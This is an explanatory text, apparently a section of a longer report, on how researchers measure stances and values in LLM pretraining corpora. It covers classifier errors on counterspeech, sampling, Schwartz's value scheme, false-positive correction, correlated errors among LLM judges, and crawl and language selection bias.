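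GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly label a reply as harmful when it had also misjudged use and mention (16 percent of replies, against 5 percent when it had judged them correctly). Quotation marks went with more errors, though they ought to help. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 labelled 25 percent of those with quotation marks as misinformation, against 10 percent of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that writers who quote word for word are usually dealing with more severe language. Both models did better when the reply used blunt words such as "lying" or "fake", so they were more likely to mistake a calm, careful correction for support of the error it corrected.

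A better prompt removed much of the problem. When Gligorić and colleagues defined the distinction for GPT-4, gave it worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, it wrongly labelled 1.6 percent of replies to hate speech and 4.2 percent of replies to misinformation, but it missed slightly more of the harmful claims.

Small error rates matter when discussion greatly outnumbers promotion, as it does in FineWeb. If a labeller mistook 9 percent of the pages that discuss hate and violence for pages that promote them, it would wrongly add about 0.3 percent of all pages to the promoting group, as many as Mendu and colleagues counted in that group. Replies to hate speech are not typical web pages, so the error rate on web pages could be higher or lower.

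Later work shows progress mainly on short, artificial sentences. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in which one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns using it. The best of five simple classifiers labelled both sentences correctly in 82 percent of the pairs. A frontier language model made no mistakes on the full test, but Yadav and Bhardwaj had used the same model to write it, so its score is an upper bound.

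Hate speech detectors do worse on ordinary text than on constructed test sentences. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured detectors' average precision, which reflects how well they rank hateful text above the rest. It was 87 percent on constructed sentences and 9 percent on a random sample of tweets. Many of the harmless tweets with high scores only mentioned hate. In one, the writer asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in five commercial moderation services. They examined 928 false alarms by hand and found that counterspeech made up between 6 and 9 percent of each service's false alarms.

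Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, a definition of hate speech and a representative sample of tweets. The model caught much of the hate speech, but most of what it flagged was harmless. They analysed the causes of false alarms only for older classifiers, so it is unknown what share of GPT-5.1's false alarms came from confusing mention with use.

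Members of a group may use a slur against that group with pride, while an outsider may use the same word as an attack, and the text may not reveal who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on three such slurs, and members of the affected communities judged each example. None of the eight reliably matched their judgments. The paper argues that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the judgment needed, which suggests a limit to the remedy that worked for Gligorić and colleagues.

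### Values in what writers choose to depict

One objection to leaving reports and fiction out of the count is that writers also express values through their choice of whom to quote, which events to describe and which characters to reward. A reporter who quotes nine angry shopkeepers and one cyclist produces an article that leans against the closure without endorsing anything. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025), which tests its method on Korean news, cites earlier research showing that the choice of sources helps determine an article's stance. In this method, one model labels the stance of shorter segments, and a second model uses those labels to judge the whole article.

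A count limited to explicit endorsements would miss values that writers take for granted, especially in fiction. A storyteller whose generous characters prosper and whose mean ones suffer is recommending generosity, even if no sentence in the story says so. Thousands of such stories could be better evidence that people value generosity than opinion columns are, because few columnists bother to argue that generosity is good.

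Reports and fiction are worth studying, but they should not be added to the endorsements, because how often writers depict something is weak evidence that they approve of it. Crime novels contain far more murders than the towns they are set in, but their authors and readers do not favour murder. A labeller has to judge approval from how the story treats the act, which requires reading most of the plot. Even then, the ending can mislead, since good people die in many tragedies that do not condemn them. It is better to ask whether the work as a whole rewards or condemns something, and to record the answer separately.

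An analyst can also calculate how much the objection could matter. If the writers of all 35 reported and fictional passages in the worked count sympathised with V, the two sides would tie at 80 each. If all 35 writers were hostile, V would lose by 115 to 45. Support for V therefore lies between 28 and 50 percent of the 160 passages, which is not a majority even at the upper limit. Leaving out the 35 disputed passages puts support at 36 percent of the remaining 125.

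The 160 disputed passages should stay in the dataset with their labels, because a model trains on all of them, and whether it learns to distinguish a fictional villain's views from a sincere advocate's is a separate empirical question.

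## Measuring stances and values in billions of documents

To estimate the views in a corpus, analysts draw a sample, pick out the relevant documents, have a classifier label the stance or value in each, and use the labels to estimate the share of documents expressing each one. They use a sample because classifying a whole corpus would take too long. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to sort 100,000 documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. At that rate, classifying the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after Ai2 deduplicated its data for Olmo 3 would take more than 260 years.

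### Drawing the sample

The simplest design gives every document an equal chance of being sampled. Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, an algorithm that does this in one pass through a corpus of any length. It keeps the first *N* documents, then admits each later document *i* with probability *N*/*i*. Each time it admits a document, it discards a random one of the *N* it already holds. A document admitted at step *i* remains in the sample after the next step with probability *i*/(*i* + 1), after the one following that with probability (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), and so on. Multiplying *N*/*i* by these terms gives *N*/*M*, where *M* is the number of documents in the corpus, regardless of the document's position.

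Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora. They excluded collections of code and mathematics and removed text that was not in English, so their shares describe English prose. A uniform sample works poorly for rare subjects. If one document in 100,000 takes a side on car-free streets, a sample of 200,000 will contain about two such documents, too few to estimate the share on each side.

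Searching by keyword finds more documents. For a US Supreme Court case on lethal injection, Xu and colleagues searched Dolma with terms such as "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties, and retrieved 206 documents. Such a search misses people who use other words, and it probably favours writers who follow the courts, because it includes the parties' names. Some search terms are also partisan. The prompt that Ceron and colleagues gave their classifier lists "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, though both refer to the same American tax. An analyst who searched for only one of them would bias the sample before classifying it.

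Xu and colleagues tested their retrieval by repeatedly dropping 20 percent of the documents, and the measured leanings did not shift significantly. So the results don't depend on a handful of documents. However, the test can't detect documents that the keywords missed, because the dropped and remaining documents all came from the same search.

One compromise is to use a lightweight model to predict which documents are relevant and sample those more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) takes this approach to rare content on a platform, giving each document a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is its probability of selection. If an analyst samples one in ten of the documents that look relevant and one in 1,000 of the rest, each sampled document in the first group stands for ten, and each in the second for 1,000. With these weights, the estimate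 again covers the whole corpus, but one sampled relevant document that the model misclassified as irrelevant affects it as much as 100 that the model flagged.

### Schwartz's circle of values

A stance classifier has to be given a position to look for, and nobody can list every position that matters. Many analysts therefore classify broader values instead, mostly with a scheme that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed from questionnaires in many countries. The scheme has ten basic values, which *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) defines roughly as follows, shown here in Schwartz's grouping.

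| Group | Value | What it prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms |
| | Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion |
| | Security | Safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
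| | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, in this order, with self-direction next to universalism. Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict, so someone who cares a lot about tradition will probably care less about stimulation. A later version divides the circle into 19 values. For example, it splits universalism into tolerance, concern for people and concern for nature, and it adds humility as a new value.

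People can take the same stance because of different values. In this scheme, the resident's concern for her children's safety counts as security, while a neighbour who wants the high street closed for cleaner air expresses universalism.

The older way to find values in text is to count words from a dictionary. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, give the example of a writer whose goal since childhood has been to become a pilot. A dictionary scores this as self-direction because it lists "goal" under that value. Ye and colleagues instead had one language model break 791 people's blogs into short statements of what the writer noticed or wanted, and a second model judge which values each statement supported or opposed. For the four groups of values in Schwartz's circle, the two methods' scores had correlations between 0.04 and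 0.09. Ye and colleagues count these correlations in favour of their method because they have the expected sign, but they are so small that one method's scores barely predict the other's. A finding about the values in a corpus may therefore depend mainly on the choice of tool.

### What the classifiers learned from

Most value classifiers learn from text that people have labelled by hand. A widely used collection comes from Touché, a series of competitions in the computer analysis of arguments. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes its 9,324 arguments, which come from six sources, including newspaper editorials, a European Union consultation and Islamic religious texts. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for 54 specific values, grouped into 20 broader categories. But 79 percent of the arguments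 come from a single source, for which crowdworkers wrote one argument for and one against a topic. A classifier trained on this collection therefore learns mostly from views that people stated on request, and may do worse on posts that people wrote because they cared about the subject.

For a later competition, the organisers assembled about 3,000 longer texts in several languages, labelled sentence by sentence. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) reports that the best entry scored an F1 of only 0.39 at detecting which of the 19 values a sentence refers to. It scored 0.63 on concern for nature and zero on humility. The best score for deciding the direction of a reference was 0.83, which suggests that judging whether a value is relevant is much harder. Newer models may do better.

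The dataset's direction labels also need careful reading, because they record whether a sentence describes a value as attained or constrained. "Burglars emptied three houses last night" describes security as constrained, though its writer presumably wants security. An analyst who took "constrained" to mean "opposed" would wrongly count such reports as opposition to security.

### Nine million Reddit posts

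Borenstein and colleagues applied Schwartz's ten values to Reddit communities. They collected posts and comments from January to August 2022 and kept those in English with at least ten words and ten upvotes, from communities with at least 5,000 subscribers, taking no more than 1,000 items from each community. This left 11,616 communities and nine million items according to the body of the paper, or over six million according to its abstract. Since upvotes express readers' approval, the upvote filter favours each community's popular views over dissenting ones.

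One model estimated the probability that an item expressed each value. If the probability exceeded 0.5, a second model scored the item's stance toward the value from −1 to 1. A community's relevance score, which corresponds to salience, is the average probability over all its items. Its stance score, which corresponds to direction, is the average stance over only the items that passed the threshold. For example, r/religion and r/atheism both discuss tradition a great deal, and both scored as negative toward it. Communities for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy were strongly negative toward conformity.

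To validate the first model, annotators ranked sets of three items by how strongly they related to a value. The annotators' rankings correlated with each other at 0.63, and the model's ranking correlated with their average at 0.51. On 200 items that the first model had marked as relevant with high confidence, the stance model scored an F1 of 0.72, excluding items that the annotators considered neutral or unrelated. Borenstein and colleagues did not label a random sample of posts, because few would have expressed any Schwartz value. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves unknown how often the classifier finds values in ordinary posts that have none. Comparisons between communities can still be valid if these false positives are about equally common in each, but even then the classifier could not reliably estimate what percentage of Reddit expresses tradition.

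The comparison with surveys gave mixed results. Across the subreddits of the 50 US states, the relevance of tradition correlated at 0.55 with how conservative a state's residents said they were and at 0.63 with how religious they said they were. Across 32 countries and all ten values, the average correlation with Schwartz's own questionnaires was −0.03. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit's users differ from survey respondents, or that people express themselves differently online. The state comparison used relevance rather than stance, so it can't show whether people in conservative states write about tradition more favourably or only more often.

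### When readers disagree about the label

Classifying posts this way assumes that each post has a correct label. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Whose Values?*. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and used GPT-4o to select those likely to express the rarer values. Another 1,079 people each rated 30 posts, producing 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Raters scored each of the 19 values from 0 (absent) to 6, after training and a short test that screened out people who had misunderstood the values.

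The raters still disagreed a lot. Epstein and colleagues correlated how pairs of raters ranked the 19 values for the same post, and the average correlation was 0.20. This measure exaggerates disagreement because most values score zero on most posts. If two raters each see a slight trace of one value, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative. If both see no values, the pair is excluded. The raw scores are easier to interpret. An individual's rating for humility differed from the average of the other raters by 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.4 for personal security. All raters of a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it, and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

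Some of this disagreement reflects stable differences between raters rather than carelessness. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly a rater held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Without further training, GPT-4o's agreement with individual raters was 0.17, lower than the raters' agreement with one another. After training on the posts where raters agreed most, it reached 0.29. A model that also used a rater's answers to 25 calibration questions reached 0.33.

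A majority vote hides disagreement among readers. Suppose 40 percent of readers see humility in each of 100 posts. The majority label is "no" every time, so the estimated amount of humility is zero. Recording the share of readers who see a value in each post avoids this, but the estimate then measures how much of that value a particular group of readers perceives, and the analyst has to say who those readers are. There may still be a fact about whether the writer valued humility, but the disagreement shows that a short post is often not enough to determine it.

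Stances on concrete policies are closer to having one correct label. Two annotators for Ceron and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

High agreement can also come from training the annotators together. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) is an early audit of the values in preference datasets, the collections of model answers that developers use in post-training. Five researchers discussed a list of seven value categories at length before labelling 200 examples independently, and their agreement was 0.85. This shows that people can learn to apply one set of rules consistently, but other readers might choose different ones.

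Researchers labelled 6,501 examples from an Anthropic dataset by the main value each expressed. Information seeking accounted for 37 percent, wisdom and knowledge for 31 percent, and justice and rights for 3 percent. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over three full datasets. For the Anthropic dataset, they pooled the answers that annotators had chosen with the rejected ones, so the resulting shares describe what the conversations were about more than what the annotators preferred.

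### Correcting for false positives

Even where a correct label exists, counting a classifier's labels gives a biased share. Two error rates determine the bias. Sensitivity is the proportion of documents with a view that the classifier flags, and specificity is the proportion of documents without it that the classifier leaves alone. The share that it flags is then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

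and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It matters most when what is being counted is rare. If 3 percent of 100,000 documents express a view, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent would be expected to flag 7,250 documents, of which 4,850 would be false positives.

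| | Express the view | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 4,850 | 7,250 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 92,150 | 92,750 |
| All documents | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 7.25 percent of documents, more than twice the true share, and two thirds of those it flags do not express the view. The correction recovers the true share: (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75 = 3 percent.

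The analyst has to estimate specificity from hand-labelled documents. If the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of 200 documents that don't express the view, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 92 to 98 percent. The corrected share then runs from −1 percent, which is impossible, to almost 7 percent. With 10,000 such documents, the corrected share runs from about 2.4 to 3.6 percent. These ranges treat sensitivity as known, so the real ranges are wider. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a way to calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates.

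False positives also make lopsided debates look more balanced than they are. Suppose 3 percent of documents support a policy and 1 percent oppose it, so that direction is 0.50. If the classifier finds 80 percent of the documents on each side, but also wrongly assigns to each side 2.5 percent of the documents that don't belong there, the measured direction is 0.19.

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how much better the classifier is than guessing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a small denominator magnifies every error in the correction's inputs. The denominator can also change with the material being classified. For one LLM judge, it was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's.

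Error rates measured on one kind of text may be useless on another. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used for political leaning recognised 86 percent of the neutral articles in a test set from popular US news sites. At that rate, it would flag about 14 percent of a corpus that contained no political text. It flagged only 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents on average, so it must recognise a much higher share of neutral documents on web text. Using the 86 percent figure to correct the flagged share for classifier errors gives a negative result. Their second test set came from web documents but contained no neutral ones, so neither test can show how many of the flagged documents were false alarms.

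The remedy is to hand-label a random sample from the corpus itself. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* adds that if the main sample used unequal probabilities, the labelled sample should use the same design and weights. For something very rare, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applies the correction only to documents found by a first search. It studies mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. These occur in roughly one report in a thousand, but in 78 percent of the search hits that reviewers checked. The correction is stable within the hits, but it cannot recover cases that the search missed.

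Fiedler also tests an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the share in the hand-labelled sample. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the share the classifier finds in the large sample and the share it finds in the labelled one. PPI++ doesn't divide by a measure of the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier harms its estimates less.

### A language model as the judge

Most recent stance classifiers are themselves language models. They were trained on corpora much like the ones they label, and post-training gave them further leanings. If these leanings affect the labels, the estimate partly measures the classifier. The problem is worse when an analyst compares the corpus with a model, because the same leaning may affect both the corpus estimate and the model's results, making them appear to agree. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to score documents, and it was also one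 of the eight models whose leanings they compared with the corpora.

A model can recognise a view without sharing it, but there is evidence that models' habits distort their counts. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label 280 tweets about abortion. Human annotators had marked 67.5 percent as opposed, while the models marked between 28 and 44 percent, labelling many of the others "none". Trying four different prompts did not fix this. On news articles, the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used found 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, mostly mistaking the rest for neutral. It would therefore make an evenly divided set look 56 percent right-leaning.

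A classifier can get a total right by accident when its errors cancel. One of Kotte's models estimated that 43.0 percent of a set of tweets were hate speech, which matched the human labels, although it missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 24 percent of the harmless ones. In a corpus where 3 percent of the text was hateful, the same error rates would produce an estimate of about 25 percent.

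Analysts can also influence the result through their choice of model and prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of the hypotheses tested, and a few rewordings of a prompt could make almost any result look statistically significant. Choosing the model and prompt before seeing the results keeps analysts from picking the ones that give the result they want, but annotation errors can still lead to wrong conclusions.

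Hand-labelled samples are the most direct check on a judge, provided the labellers don't see its answers. Epstein and colleagues found that labellers have leanings too, so a panel should include people from different sides of the question, and the analyst should report each side's labels separately.

Using several models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent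 to 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared how nine models from seven developers judged the relationship between pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91 percent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost always have matched it when unanimous.

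These experiments tested judgments of answer quality and of logical relations between sentences, and errors in judging stance could be more or less alike than the errors measured there. It is also unclear how to choose judges that differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers were about as correlated as those from the same developer. When they mixed strong and weak models, they got more independent information, but the majority vote was slightly less accurate on one of their two test sets.

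The most independent checks don't use a classifier. Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets that human annotators had already rated as left- or right-leaning. They called this estimate classifier-free, but they counted only documents that their classifier had marked as left or right. Counting every document from those outlets would make the check independent of the classifier. The result would still depend on the list of outlets, which had 74 on the left and 20 on the right.

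Writers sometimes label their own text. On the European Union consultation site that supplied some of the Touché arguments, users marked about 35 percent of the comments in one dataset as for or against the proposal under discussion. Star ratings on product reviews are similar labels. An analyst can hide these labels from the judge and check whether it recovers them, which tests the judge against the writers' own stated views rather than another reader's opinion.

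## Whose text is written, crawled and kept

Accurate labels show which views the text in a corpus supports, but they can't show whose views are missing. A resident's opinion of the high street gets into a corpus only if she uses the internet, writes about the street in public, and does so on a page that crawlers may copy. A crawler then has to copy the page, and the filters have to keep it. The probability that the corpus includes person *j* is the product of these steps, each conditional on the ones before:

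*πⱼ* = P(online) × P(writes publicly) × P(page open to crawlers) × P(crawled) × P(kept)

Small disadvantages compound, so a group with 80 percent of another group's chance of passing each of the five steps has only 33 percent of the other's chance of passing all five.

Suppose most opponents in the town who wrote about the closure did so in a members-only group, and the filters removed a larger share of their short comments than of the supporters' long posts.

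| Residents who | Supporters | Opponents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the town | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Use the internet | 3,800 | 5,400 | 41% |
| Wrote publicly about the closure | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Wrote on a page open to crawlers | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Had a page in the crawl | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Had a page left after filtering | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Most of the town's residents oppose the closure, but most of the posts in the corpus support it, even though neither the crawler nor the filters selected posts based on what they argued.

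### The bias of a raw average

As before, *yⱼ* is 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else. If each author counts once, the corpus is expected to contain Σ *πⱼ* authors, of whom Σ *πⱼyⱼ* are supporters. The measured share is therefore about Σ *πⱼyⱼ* / Σ *πⱼ*. Subtracting the true share gives the bias:

bias ≈ mean(*πy*) / mean(*π*) − mean(*y*) = [mean(*πy*) − mean(*π*) × mean(*y*)] / mean(*π*)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between inclusion probability and view, so

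bias ≈ Cov(*π*, *y*) / mean(*π*)

In the town, a supporter's chance of inclusion is 6 in 4,000, or 0.0015, and the average resident's is 0.001. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.0015 − 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0002. Dividing by the average chance, 0.001, gives 0.20, the 20-point gap between 40 and 60 percent.

Halving everyone's chance of inclusion halves both the covariance and the mean, so the bias doesn't change. A filter that discards 90 percent of pages at random adds no bias on average, while a much milder one can add bias if it discards more from one side. This can happen without the filter detecting the view itself, if it depends on something correlated with the view, such as age, occupation or language. The same formula gives the bias of the share of documents if *πⱼ* becomes person *j*'s expected number of documents in the corpus.

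### Why more text does not help

It is tempting to think that a corpus by millions of people must be roughly right. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it need not be. He replaces the probability *πⱼ* with a record of what happened, which is 1 if the data include person *j* and 0 if they don't. The formula then holds exactly. If *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, this record has a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations, and dividing by *f*, gives

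error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between inclusion and view across the whole population, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the view. The number of people in the data matters only as a fraction of the population.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls in the final weeks together reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimated that the correlation between reporting a vote preference and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With voters evenly split, *σ* is 0.5, and the size of the error is

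0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of *n* people has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, which equals that error when *n* is about 400. So 2.3 million responses are worth about 400 random ones. An analyst who took them for a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points, and the truth would lie about 75 standard errors from the estimate. Adding responses of the same kind would shrink the reported margin and leave the estimate almost as wrong. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

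A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it sounds, because when the data include only 1 percent of an evenly split population, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1. In Meng's example, it means that 0.95 percent of one side answered and 1.05 percent of the other. Selection into a web corpus could easily be more uneven than that. If people on one side of an evenly split question were twice as likely to be included, an estimate from the corpus would put support for their side at 67 percent. A random sample of nine people would typically give an equally accurate estimate, however many millions of people had written the corpus.

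An analyst can't estimate *ρ* from the corpus alone, because it has no data on the people who were left out. They need an outside figure, such as an election result or a representative survey, to measure and correct the bias.

US health authorities counted COVID-19 vaccine doses, so survey estimates of uptake could be checked against an official figure. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with that figure. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, its estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited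 by post from a random sample of addresses, was about 4 points off, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The errors came partly from who answered. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 points even after weighting by age and gender. But the Census Bureau also weighted by education and race, and its estimates were still far off. The errors had been only a few points in January and grew afterward, so the surveys got the trend wrong too. An analyst who compares two crawls from different years could misjudge a trend in the same way.

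Analysts also cannot count on knowing the direction of the error. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys missed the vaccination rate by a statistically significant margin. Of those 29, 24 overestimated it, yet seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated it. A larger survey can also be less accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 percent, against 14 percent for one with 2,700.

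Everyone who took part in these surveys was asked the same question. People who write on the web choose the question as well as whether to answer it, so those with strong feelings about it are probably even more overrepresented there than in the surveys.

### Languages and countries

Roughly a fifth of the world's people speak English, but at least twice that share of the web is in English. English is the main language of about 41 percent of the pages in a 2026 crawl, according to Momentic (2026), a marketing firm summarising Common Crawl's guide. W3Techs (2026), which tracks the technology that websites use, finds that 49.7 percent of websites are in English. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

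Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that African languages account for 0.057 percent of Common Crawl's pages. That is about 1.2 million pages in a crawl of 2.1 billion. Common Crawl recognises 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Gujarati, one of India's larger languages, is also scarce, with about 65 million native speakers but only 0.0127 percent of pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automated compilation of Common Crawl's statistics.

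The 0.057 percent is a record, and it shows how much a crawl depends on where it starts. Common Crawl works outward from a list of known domains, as it explains in *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026), so it can easily miss a community whose sites are neither on the list nor linked from it. Data Science for Social Impact, a laboratory at the University of Pretoria, had 85 volunteers in 19 countries suggest 700 starting addresses in 34 languages. The next crawl had 343,000 more pages in African languages, and the number of pages in Setswana nearly quadrupled, which the laboratory attributes to the campaign. If it is right, the volunteers noticeably changed the archive's mix of languages, though the number of people speaking those languages stayed the same.

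The language figures also depend on CLD2, the program Common Crawl uses to label each page's language. Common Crawl says it can identify 160 languages. A developer who selects Hausa pages will miss any that are labelled as Arabic. Pages in other languages can also be mislabelled as African-language pages. From a shortlist of 892,000 pages in the enlarged crawl, the laboratory kept only the 109,062 that two other detectors agreed were in an African language.

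Language is also a poor proxy for location, since a Nigerian columnist who writes in English adds to the English share. Web addresses are another rough guide. In 2026, 29.7 percent of Common Crawl's pages were on European country domains such as .de, 8.9 percent on Asian ones and 0.61 percent on African ones, though Asia has well over half of the world's people and Africa nearly a fifth. But 45 percent of pages were on .com and .net, which anyone can use. American sites mostly use those domains, and North America's country domains had only 1.6 percent of pages.

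Spelling and vocabulary can suggest whether English text is American or British. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted occurrences of 1,813 pairs of American and British variants in six corpora, using samples for RedPajama and Dolma. Some pairs differ in spelling ("color" and "colour"), others in vocabulary ("elevator" and "lift"). A separate method, based on how often short phrases appear in American and British books, correctly identified the country of 93 percent of 1,500 news passages.

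| Corpus | American spelling | American vocabulary | American phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| RefinedWeb | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma | 77% | 68% | 75% |

American forms were also 76 percent of the matches in 21 post-training datasets. These percentages don't measure the share of writers who are American, because people elsewhere use American spellings too. India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British conventions, but an Indian whose employer is in Texas may well write "color", and so may a Brazilian programmer. The counts do suggest that people who learned British conventions, many of them in former colonies with very large populations, wrote a minority of the English text. That would probably shift a measured view a great deal on gun ownership and very little on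 whether parents should love their children.

### Who turns crawlers away

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. Compliance is voluntary, but tests in 2025 found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined these files on the million most visited websites. In August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of the sites blocked OpenAI's crawler and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most popular sites, a quarter blocked OpenAI's.

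News outlets differed most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 outlets with ratings of their politics and accuracy from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Outlets rated as | Share blocking OpenAI's crawler |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High in factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |

Suppose there were equal numbers of neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, all publishing the same amount. Before any blocking, each group would supply a third of the text. After blocking at these rates, neutral outlets would supply 19 percent, left-leaning ones 37 percent and right-leaning ones 44 percent. Blocking would therefore lower the neutral share of a corpus more than it would shift the balance between left and right, which would go from 50–50 to 46–54.

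To look beyond news, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a measure of how often registered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter had shared links to each of 15,200 domains. Of the domains that both groups shared, 18.5 percent blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7 percent of the domains with strongly partisan audiences on either side. The gap is recent. In September 2022, 2.6 percent of the domains shared by both groups and 3.0 percent of the partisan ones blocked Common Crawl.

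Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from the strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. These shares are so high that they presumably leave out domains with no audience score. If every domain published equally, blocking at the rates above would raise the share from 27.7 to about 30.4 percent, close to the observed 31.0. Blocking is therefore a plausible cause, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim it is the cause, and other things changed in those years, including what people published.

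The effect on any given model depends on the developer and the date. Several large newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block others, so OpenAI may have neutral reporting that its competitors lack. Older crawls also contain pages that owners have since closed to crawlers. More than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, came from pages that were closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Some owners may not know that they are blocking anyone, because, according to Momentic, network providers now often block crawlers by default.

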